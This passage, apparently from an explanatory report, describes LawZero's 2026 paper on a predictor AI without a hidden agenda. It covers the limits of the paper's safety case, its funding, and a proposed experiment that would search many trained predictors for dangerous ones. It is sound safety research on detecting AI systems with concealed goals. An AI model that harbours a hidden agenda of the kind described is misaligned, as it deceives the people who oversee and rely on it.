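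LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the safety case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. The case does not cover misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built around the predictor. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale. TVN24's Polish news report *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* says Canada has committed 150 million Canadian dollars to the project and Germany has announced 100 million euros.

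The July paper contains no experiments, but it proposes one that could refute its claim about R. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would show that R is not small, but finding none would not prove the claim, because the search could have missed them.
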